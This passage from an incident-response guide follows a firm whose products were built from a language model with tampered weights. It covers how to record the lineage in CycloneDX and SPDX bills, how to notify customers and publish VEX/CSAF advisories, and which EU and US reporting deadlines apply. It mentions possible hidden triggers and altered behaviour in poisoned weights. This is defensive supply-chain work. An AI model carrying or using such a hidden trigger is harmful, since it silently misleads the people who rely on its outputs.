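The Key Performance Indicators cluster rarely matters, since uptime, response times and robustness scores don't help a team find a tampered file. The Infrastructure cluster is mainly useful in a code compromise, when a team needs to know which frameworks and runtime software were on a machine. In the Security Properties cluster, the vulnerability link and the supplier's security contact are useful, but a list of certifications isn't. The system-level cluster helps with tracing if it lists the components and how data moves between them.

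The G7 group also considered an element for how much a system can decide or do by itself. It recognised that this could help in assessing the impact of a compromise, but left it out, partly because countries may handle the subject differently. A team can add the information itself to help it judge which systems are most at risk. For example, a doctored chat template is much more dangerous in an agent that can run commands than in a tool that drafts replies for staff to read.

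### The records for M, A1 and Q

Most SBOMs use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, and its current version is 1.7. According to CycloneDX, each newly generated bill should have a unique serial number, and anyone who modifies an existing bill should keep that number and raise the bill's version by one. This fits CISA's distinction between a new build, whose bill gets a new serial number and version 1, and a revision, which keeps the old serial number and moves from version 1 to version 2.

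The firm had shipped Q 1.4 to its six customers with a bill generated from source code. That bill listed M as "main" without a hash and didn't give a parent for A1. Here is the main part of the revised bill for Q 1.4. Angle brackets stand for full values, which a real file would need to pass validation.

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:<same ID as the first bill for Q 1.4>",
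  "version": 2,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "<14 March, 09:00 UTC>",
    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "post-build" }],
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Q",
      "version": "1.4",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "<hash of Q 1.4>" }],
      "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
        {
          "bom-ref": "m-mar",
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
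          "name": "M",
          "version": "<commit of 3 March>",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "<hash of M-Mar>" }]
        },
        {
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "A1",
          "version": "<training run of 6 March>",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "<hash of old A1>" }],
          "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
            {
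              "type": "machine-learning-model",
              "name": "M",
              "version": "<commit of 3 March>"
            }
          ] }
        }
      ] }
    }
  },
  "annotations": [{
    "subjects": ["m-mar"],
    "annotator": { "organization": { "name": "<the firm>" } },
    "timestamp": "<14 March, 09:00 UTC>",
    "text": "Publisher reports that an intruder replaced these weights."
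  }]
}
```

In CycloneDX, the "pedigree" field records a component's lineage, including its ancestors, which are the components it is derived from. Q has two ancestors, M and A1. M is also an ancestor of A1, so it appears twice. CycloneDX has no component type for adapters, so the firm lists A1 as a model.

The annotation describes the tampering. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* separates annotations, which may contain opinion or commentary, from the inventory. The firm can check the hashes itself, but it relies on the publisher's account for its statement about the intruder.

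The new bill, for Q 1.5, has the same structure. This table compares all three bills.

| Field | Q 1.4, first bill | Q 1.4, revised bill | Q 1.5, new bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | First ID | First ID | Second ID |
| Version of the bill | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lifecycle phase | Pre-build | Post-build | Post-build |
| Q | No hash | Hash of the shipped file | Hash of the new file |
| M | "main", no hash | Commit of 3 March, hash from the sealed copy | Commit of 11 February, hash from the February backup |
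| A1 | Name only | Trained on 6 March from M-Mar | Trained on 13 March from M-Feb |
| Annotation | None | Notice of the tampering | None |

The firm makes the same changes to M and A1 in the bills for the summary service on its own servers.

M's weights fit in one file, which keeps the example simple. CycloneDX records each of a component's hashes as an algorithm and a value, without a file name, so if a model's weights are split across five files, each file needs its own entry in the bill. The chat template and configuration should have entries too.

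A CycloneDX file can pass validation and still be useless in an incident, because the only required top-level fields are the format's name and version. The other top-level fields, including the serial number and the list of components, are optional.

CycloneDX expects Ecma International, which publishes the standard, to approve version 2.0 in December, and promises that existing SBOMs will continue to work. The new version will let an author attach the evidence, method and level of confidence to each claim. The firm could then record that an engineer had read M's files without loading them, which is why it treats the tampering as only a change in behaviour.

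### The same lineage in SPDX

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, records lineage as separate statements that connect one item to another. Each model is an "AIPackage" with its own identifier, and a relationship links them:

```
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "spdxId": "https://firm.example/relationships/m-mar",
  "creationInfo": "_:creation",
  "from": "https://firm.example/models/m-mar",
  "relationshipType": "ancestorOf",
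  "to": [
    "https://firm.example/models/a1-6-march",
    "https://firm.example/models/q-1.4"
  ]
}
```

This records M-Mar as an ancestor of both the old A1 and Q 1.4. The firm has to describe M-Mar only once, and can add another descendant to the list if it finds one. CycloneDX can also list a model's descendants in its pedigree field, but the firm's CycloneDX bills list only ancestors. That makes it easy to see everything one product was built from, but harder to trace forwards from a bad model.

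SPDX also has a "trainedOn" relationship, which can link C to its file of labels. Another relationship could link that file to the copy of M that produced it.

Some required fields have little to do with security. According to SPDX's *AI*, a bill conforms to the AI profile in SPDX 3.0.1 only if each model has exactly one "concluded" licence, which is the licence the bill's author has determined applies. A team in a hurry may have to look up the licence or mark it as undetermined before its bill will pass a conformance check.

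A newer version of SPDX, 3.1, is in testing. Bennet (2026) reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that it raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 and updates the AI and dataset profiles. Some features of the first release candidate may change or disappear before the final release (SPDX, 2026). During an incident, a team should use a stable version that its customers' tools can already read.

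### Weights, hosted models and unknown values

CISA's baseline doesn't require non-code files, so a supplier could reasonably leave out the weights. This is more likely because the hash field is defined as the hash of an "executable" artifact, and weights in safetensors format are data that another program reads. The G7 text uses the same wording, but its example is a hash of the weights or model file, so it is fairly clear that the field is meant to cover weights.

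CISA advises organisations to address its SBOM practices explicitly in contracts. A customer can require in the contract that bills list weights, adapters, chat templates and training datasets, each with a hash. These terms are much easier to agree on before an incident than during one.

A customer that reaches a model through an API has no file to hash. CISA and the G7 group both say that a bill's author who doesn't have the artifact should record the hash as unknown.

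The formats don't make it easy to record this, or to separate unknown values from withheld ones. In CycloneDX, the value of a hash must be a string of hexadecimal digits of a fixed length, so a validator would reject the word "unknown". The author can leave out the hash and add a property, which is a free pair of name and value:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "<name of the hosted model>",
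  "version": "<dated version from the provider>",
  "properties": [
    { "name": "firm:hash-status", "value": "unknown" },
    { "name": "firm:parent-status", "value": "withheld by provider" }
  ]
}
```

A person can read this, but the firm invented the property names, so a customer's software will probably ignore them. CycloneDX has a public list where organisations can register names for wider use. Its "compositions" field can state how complete part of a bill is.

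In SPDX, the standard value NoAssertionElement can stand in for an unknown parent. Authors can also use it for information they have chosen not to give, so it needs a comment saying whether the parent is unknown or withheld.

### Common errors

The most damaging error is to overwrite the old bill. Suppose the firm had put the contents of Q 1.5 into the existing bill and raised its version to 2. Under CycloneDX, software that finds several bills with the same serial number should use the latest version. Customers still running Q 1.4 would then see a bill listing only clean components and might conclude that their copy was safe.

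A team can also copy a hash from the publisher's page instead of computing it from its own files. By 14 March, M's publisher has restored the good weights, so its page shows the hash of M-Feb. If the firm had copied that hash into the revised bill for Q 1.4, the bill would have listed clean weights for a build made from tampered ones. Computing the hash of the sealed copy takes a few minutes and avoids the problem.

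It's easy to update the base model but miss its descendants when different people maintain the records. An engineer might change M to the February commit in every bill but leave the old A1 in place because its name hasn't changed. CISA also allows a bill to link to separate SBOMs for its components, so the new bill for Q could still point to the bill for the old A1. After any change to a base model, someone should follow its lineage forwards and check every bill along the way.

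A bill generated from source code may not match the shipped build. The firm produced a draft bill for Q 1.5 on the night of 13 March, straight after building the model. An engineer then restored the February wording of the summary prompt during testing. Q's package includes that prompt, so the draft listed the hash of a file customers would never receive. The firm generated the final bill from the finished package on 16 March and marked its phase as "post-build". For its hosted services it uses "operations", the CycloneDX phase for an inventory of what is running.

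An automatic check of the format could miss any of these errors. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* criticises the 2026 baseline for this gap. CISA treats measures of accuracy and completeness as outside its scope, but suggests using tools that analyse the finished software to find components the SBOM doesn't list. Such tools are better at finding libraries than at recognising that a file of weights came from M. For models, the firm has a colleague compare each bill with the hashes of the release files.

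### Which AI fields are worth the effort

Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs from August 2021 to July 2025, liked much of the G7 list. But he told Infosecurity Magazine (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*) that much of it is difficult to measure, or even to define precisely enough for different organisations to use consistently.

This objection is strongest for fields such as robustness, known limitations and a dataset's statistical properties. Two companies could test the same model's robustness in different ways and report figures that nobody can compare. A customer that relied on those figures might be worse off than one with no figures.

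Companies are much less likely to disagree about the fields an incident depends on. Any two companies that hash the same file with the same algorithm will get the same value, and a full commit identifier works equally well everywhere. Lineage leaves some room for disagreement. Most people would agree that M is the parent of A1, because the firm fine-tuned A1 from it, but they might disagree about C, which learned from M's labels but contains none of its weights. The G7 text mentions distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, as part of lineage, so a careful supplier would include M in C's record. The supplier should also state the kind of link, so that recipients can judge how much it matters.

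The G7 group itself raises a second objection, that an SBOM for AI is "not sufficient" on its own to increase security along the supply chain. The group wants suppliers to connect these bills to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. That connection works best when a database already lists the bad component. On 12 March no database listed M's tampered weights and the publisher had given no hashes, so even a perfect bill would not have triggered an alert. Someone had to read the announcement and search the bills for M.

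Good bills would have sped up the search. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency's notice about the G7 list, lists shorter response times among the benefits. It gives no figures, but the firm's experience makes the claim plausible. Tracing took a whole morning, and the firm had overlooked ticket routing on the first day. If every product had come with a bill like the new one for Q, a search for M-Mar and its descendants would have found summaries, reply drafts, Q and routing within minutes.

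The laptop with the sales demonstration would not have appeared in a bill of materials, because nobody writes one for an experiment. Bills also depend on what suppliers know and choose to record, and bills generated from public information are usually far from complete. A team with little time should start by recording the exact version, hash and parents of every model, and the hash and source of every training dataset. These details are hard to reconstruct later, but the team's training and build scripts can record most of them automatically.

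## Telling internal teams, customers and authorities

The firm finishes its new bills of materials on 16 March, but it has had to tell people about the tampering since the 12th, because some of them can still download or run the compromised files and others have legal deadlines that start when they learn of it.

### Who needs to hear first

The firm starts with the people who can prevent the most harm by acting at once.

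| When | Who | What they need to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Within minutes | Engineers who can still download or deploy M | Which files are bad, and not to fetch, build or delete anything |
| Within minutes | Owners of the features that use M | What is going off, and who decides when it returns |
| Within the hour | Legal counsel | When the firm learned of the tampering, and which customers have the files |
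| Within the hour | Support staff | A short statement to give callers, and where to send questions |
| Within two hours | The six customers running Q | To stop Q 1.4 |
| Within two hours | M's publisher | What the firm has found, and which hashes it needs |
| The same day | The 34 hosted customers | Which features are off, and which earlier outputs to check |
| Within 24 hours | Authorities | That a reportable incident may have happened |

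The firm protects its hosted customers by switching features off on its own servers. But the six customers with their own copies of Q have to shut those copies down themselves. Until they do, their staff will keep relying on summaries from tampered weights. If the files could run code, an attacker may also have access to their machines. The firm therefore contacts these six before any other customer. It phones them because 12 March is a Friday, and an email sent that afternoon might go unread until Monday.

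The firm can wait a few hours to tell the hosted customers, but not until the investigation is over, because their staff may have acted on summaries that M-Mar wrote after 5 March. When the trace on 13 March adds ticket routing to the list, the firm writes to them again.

In the Coalition for Secure AI's example table, lawyers have the final say on external messages, which could delay the phone calls. The Coalition also recommends message templates that the company has approved in advance, so that a lawyer only has to check the details.

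### The first notice

The first notice goes out before anyone knows what the new weights do. It should state what the firm knows, what it doesn't know, which versions are affected, what to do now and when the next update will come. It should also give a hash, so that customers can find other copies. The firm sends this to the six customers at 13:00, straight after the calls:

> **Stop using Q 1.4 now.** We built Q 1.4 from a model called M. An intruder replaced M's weights on 3 March, and your copy of Q 1.4 contains the replaced weights. We don't yet know what the new weights do or whether the files could run code on your machine. Please stop Q 1.4 and disconnect the machine it runs on from your network, but leave the power on and delete nothing. From another machine, revoke every password and key that the disconnected machine could read. Search for other copies of the Q 1.4 file, whose SHA-256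 hash is <64 characters>. We will update you by 20:00 today, even if we have learned nothing new. Call <name> on <number> at any time.

The firm offers no reassurance in the notice, because at 13:00 it has no evidence to justify any. It also asks for more than will turn out to be necessary. By 20:00 the engineer has read M's files and found that only the weights changed, so the firm tells the six customers that they can reconnect the machine but must keep Q 1.4 off. It explains what the engineer checked and still recommends replacing the keys, as it is doing itself. LiteLLM also dated each update to its March notice and warned that details might change.

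### The notice that closes the matter

The firm sends its last notice to the same customers on 5 April, if it has met its other criteria for closing the incident:

> **Q 1.4 incident closed**
>
> All six customers have installed Q 1.5 and confirmed its hash. We built it from M's 11 February version, which matches a backup we made before the intrusion. We found changes only in M's weights. We still don't know what the intruder meant them to do, and our tests can't rule out a hidden behaviour in Q 1.4. Please regenerate every summary that Q 1.4 wrote, and recheck any ticket your staff acted on after reading only the summary. Please also delete any remaining copies of Q 1.4 unless your investigators need one. We attach a revised bill of materials for Q 1.4 and a new one for Q 1.5. We will write again if we learn what the weights did or find that the intruder had access earlier.

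The firm can't know that no customer was harmed, because a summary with one missing fact looks much like any other.

### VEX and CSAF advisories

A customer with hundreds of suppliers can't have staff read every notice, but its software can read VEX documents, which give each product one of four statuses.

| Status | What it means | Example from the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Under investigation | The supplier doesn't know yet | Search, on the afternoon of 12 March |
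| Affected | The customer should act, and the supplier explains how | Q 1.4 |
| Fixed | This version contains a fix | Q 1.5 |
| Not affected | The customer needn't do anything, and the supplier explains why | Search, once the engineer has read M's files |

VEX has five standard justifications for "not affected":

- The product doesn't contain the component.
- It contains the component, but not the vulnerable code.
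- It contains the vulnerable code but never runs it.
- It runs the code, but an attacker can't control it in the way an attack needs.
- The product already has protection that blocks the attack.

Suppliers can publish VEX statements in CSAF (Common Security Advisory Framework), an OASIS standard for machine-readable security advisories. A CSAF file can include a hash for each product, so a customer can match the product against an SBOM even if the two documents use different names for it.

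The four statuses suit a behaviour compromise fairly well, but the justifications don't, because they depend on a flaw staying in the code that contains it. The firm's ticket classifier, C, doesn't contain M, so the firm could truthfully use the first justification to report C as "not affected", even though C learned from M-Mar's labels. The third and fourth justifications make little sense for weights, which have no separate piece of bad code to avoid. Nobody can honestly use the fifth without knowing the trigger.

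The firm should therefore mark a product "not affected" by a behaviour compromise only when it has a full record of what went into that product, including training data and other models' outputs. Search meets that standard.

### When there is no CVE number

VEX statements usually identify a flaw by its CVE number, which comes from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. M's tampered weights have no CVE number, but CSAF's VEX profile accepts another identifier instead. A team responding to the March LiteLLM attack could have used OSV's number, PYSEC-2026-2. No database lists M's weights, so the firm has to make up its own:

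```
"vulnerabilities": [{
  "title": "Tampered weights in model M",
  "ids": [{ "system_name": "<the firm> advisories", "text": "2027-001" }],
  "notes": [{ "category": "description",
    "text": "Q 1.4 contains weights that an intruder replaced." }],
  "product_status": {
    "known_affected": ["q-1.4"],
    "fixed": ["q-1.5"],
    "known_not_affected": ["search"]
  },
  "flags": [{ "label": "component_not_present",
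    "product_ids": ["search"] }],
  "remediations": [{ "category": "vendor_fix",
    "details": "Stop Q 1.4 and install Q 1.5.",
    "product_ids": ["q-1.4"] }]
}]
```

A complete file also needs a header and a list of products, which contains the hashes. Other companies that used M will invent their own identifiers, so a customer's software may not connect their advisories with the firm's. Listing M-Mar itself, with its hash, gives the software something to match. The firm should also ask M's publisher to get a shared identifier from a public database.

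On the first day, the firm may not know enough to give every product a status. It can then use CSAF's simpler profile for responding to security incidents, which requires little more than a written description and a link to more information. Many small customers won't have software that reads CSAF, so the firm should send the plain notice as well.

### The legal deadlines

One incident can trigger several laws, and their reporting deadlines may start running at different times. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, has the text of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which covers the security of software and devices. *CRA reporting obligations*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, compares the CRA with the GDPR (data protection), NIS2 (security of important services) and DORA (financial companies). The AI Act row below is based on the law's 2024 text and the US row on the 2023 rule,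 so a lawyer should check both for later changes.

| Law | What triggers it | Whom it binds | When the clock starts, and the deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturers of software and devices on the EU market | On becoming aware: warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The controller, which decides why and how to use the data | On becoming aware: 72 hours. A supplier that handles data for a controller must tell it without undue delay |
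| NIS2 | A significant incident | "Essential" and "important" organisations in listed sectors, mostly medium-sized or larger | On becoming aware: 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report a month after the second. National laws vary |
| DORA | A major technology incident | Financial companies | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk AI systems | On becoming aware: at most 15 days, 10 for a death, and 2 for the most widespread cases |
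| US securities rules, Form 8-K | A material cybersecurity incident | US-listed companies that file this form | On deciding that the incident is material: four business days |

A company can't postpone the US deadline by putting off the decision, because the rule requires it to decide without unreasonable delay.

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would apply from August 2026 under the 2024 text. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A delay would in practice postpone this reporting duty too, since it covers only high-risk systems. Providers should check the consolidated law for the current date.

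The EU has also considered letting companies report under several of these laws through a single website. Addleshaw Goddard says the proposal is still in the legislative process, so for now a company may have to report the same incident more than once.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act in more detail

The CRA's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. Most of its other requirements start in December 2027. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the CRA generally doesn't cover software that runs remotely unless it supports a product the CRA does cover. The firm's hosted features are therefore probably not covered, but Q probably is, because customers install it on their own machines.

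An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it puts, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's systems. A malicious library release like LiteLLM's would clearly qualify if it ended up in a product. Tampered weights are a less obvious case, but they could make Q leave a complaint out of a summary without anyone noticing. Because potential harm is enough, the firm should report the incident.

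The other ground for reporting, an actively exploited vulnerability, fits less well. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it, and nobody knows whether M has a trigger or whether anyone has used it. The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* excludes flaws in other suppliers' parts if attackers can't exploit them in the finished product. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the duty to report also doesn't arise if nobody has exploited the flaw in that product.

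The reporting period starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has occurred. The manufacturer can learn of the incident from a customer's complaint or a news report, so it should record when it became reasonably certain and why.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists what each report must contain. For an incident, the 24-hour warning needs little more than the company, the product, a title and whether the company suspects malicious acts. The 72-hour notification adds when the incident happened, an initial assessment and what users can do. Severity, impact and the likely cause can wait for the final report, which is due a month after the notification. A CVE number is optional on the vulnerability form, and the incident form has no field for one.

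A company files its report through ENISA's online platform and selects the national response team for the country where it makes most of its product-security decisions. If it picks the wrong team, it may have to submit the report again. ENISA says registration takes a few minutes for someone who already has an EU Login account with multi-factor authentication, so it makes sense to set up that account before an incident.

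If a company isn't sure whether an incident is reportable, Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering a voluntary report. The law allows this, but ENISA's platform didn't yet support it in October 2026, so the company would have to contact its national team or ENISA another way. Reporting doesn't by itself increase a company's liability, but a company that fails to report when required can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

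The firm can't assume that M's publisher will report. Stewards, the CRA's term for organisations that support open-source projects, have no reporting duty until 11 December 2027, and a hobbyist who gives a model away may never have one.

### What the firm has to report

Suppose it is 2027 and the law hasn't changed since December 2026. The firm is based in the EU, isn't listed on a stock exchange and is too small for NIS2. Its ticket tools don't count as high-risk AI. The firm reads the publisher's announcement at 10:00 on 12 March and confirms at 11:30 that it built Q 1.4 from the suspect download.

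In the version with a leak, an engineer checking old reply drafts on 14 March finds one with a strange link. A customer's employee had sent the reply, and when the recipient clicked the link, it passed their home address to an unknown website.

| Time | If no personal data leaked | If personal data leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March, 11:30 | The CRA clock starts | The same |
| 12 March, 13:00 | The firm sends its notice to the six customers, as the CRA requires it to inform affected users | The same |
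| 13 March, 11:30 | CRA early warning due | The same |
| 14 March, 16:00 | – | The firm tells the customer about the leak, an hour after finding it |
| 15 March, 11:30 | CRA notification due | The same |
| 17 March, 16:00 | – | The customer's GDPR notification due |
| 15 April | CRA final report due, if the firm sent the notification on 15 March | The same |

The customer must meet the GDPR deadline for notifying the data protection authority, because the customer decides how to use its tickets and the firm only handles them on the customer's behalf. The 72 hours start when the customer hears from the firm. If the leak puts people at high risk, the customer must tell them too. The firm should send the customer whatever it has, such as the text of the reply and the time the employee sent it, and add details later.

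The GDPR may still apply when nothing leaks, as in the left-hand column, because its definition of a breach also includes unlawful changes to personal data. If a tampered summary had replaced the correct record of someone's medical complaint, a lawyer might well treat that as a breach. The firm should record its reasoning even if it decides there is nothing to report.

Customers may also have duties of their own. A bank using the firm's software might have to report under DORA, and a US-listed retailer would have to decide whether the incident is material. Neither can do this properly until the firm tells it what happened.

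### Early notice or certainty

Waiting would let the firm send one accurate message instead of several changing ones. Its customers would avoid disconnecting a machine that turns out to be safe, and its support staff would have better answers. If a company raises too many false alarms, customers will also stop reacting to them.

Still, acting on a false alarm usually does much less harm than missing a real attack. Suppose that stopping Q for a day gives a customer ten hours of extra reading, while recovering from stolen credentials would take 500 hours. If a warning today would prevent the theft and one tomorrow would be too late, the firm should send it today when the chance of theft is above 10/500, or 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but on the morning of 12 March the firm has no good reason to put the chance that low. It can limit the harm from false alarms by warning only the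 customers who have the file.

A more serious risk of speaking early is false reassurance. LiteLLM's figure of about 40 minutes was too low, so a team that had installed the package an hour after the upload could have read it and stopped checking. In an early notice, the firm should therefore need less evidence to tell people to act than to tell them they are safe. When it clears a product, it should say what it checked. Hugging Face did this only partly in its July statement.

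An early notice can also alert the attacker. This hardly matters for M, because the publisher has already announced the intrusion. But if the firm had discovered the tampering itself while the intruder still controlled the publisher's account, an early notice might prompt the intruder to delete evidence or use stolen keys before anyone could revoke them. In that case, the firm should first contact the publisher and the hub privately, through a channel the intruder can't read, and hold back any public statement until they have cut off the intruder's access. It should still phone the six customers, because telling them to stop Q 1.4 protects them without revealing how the firm found the problem.

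A known trigger needs similar care because anyone who reads it could use it against copies still running. The firm could share it with affected customers, the hub and researchers who can test derived models, then publish it once most people have replaced the model. Keeping it secret for longer would mainly hurt teams that don't yet know they have a model derived from M.

Under the CRA, a manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours. A national response team can hold back a sensitive report from its counterparts in other countries for as long as security strictly requires, but this doesn't extend the manufacturer's deadline. If the manufacturer doesn't tell its users in good time, the authorities may tell them instead.
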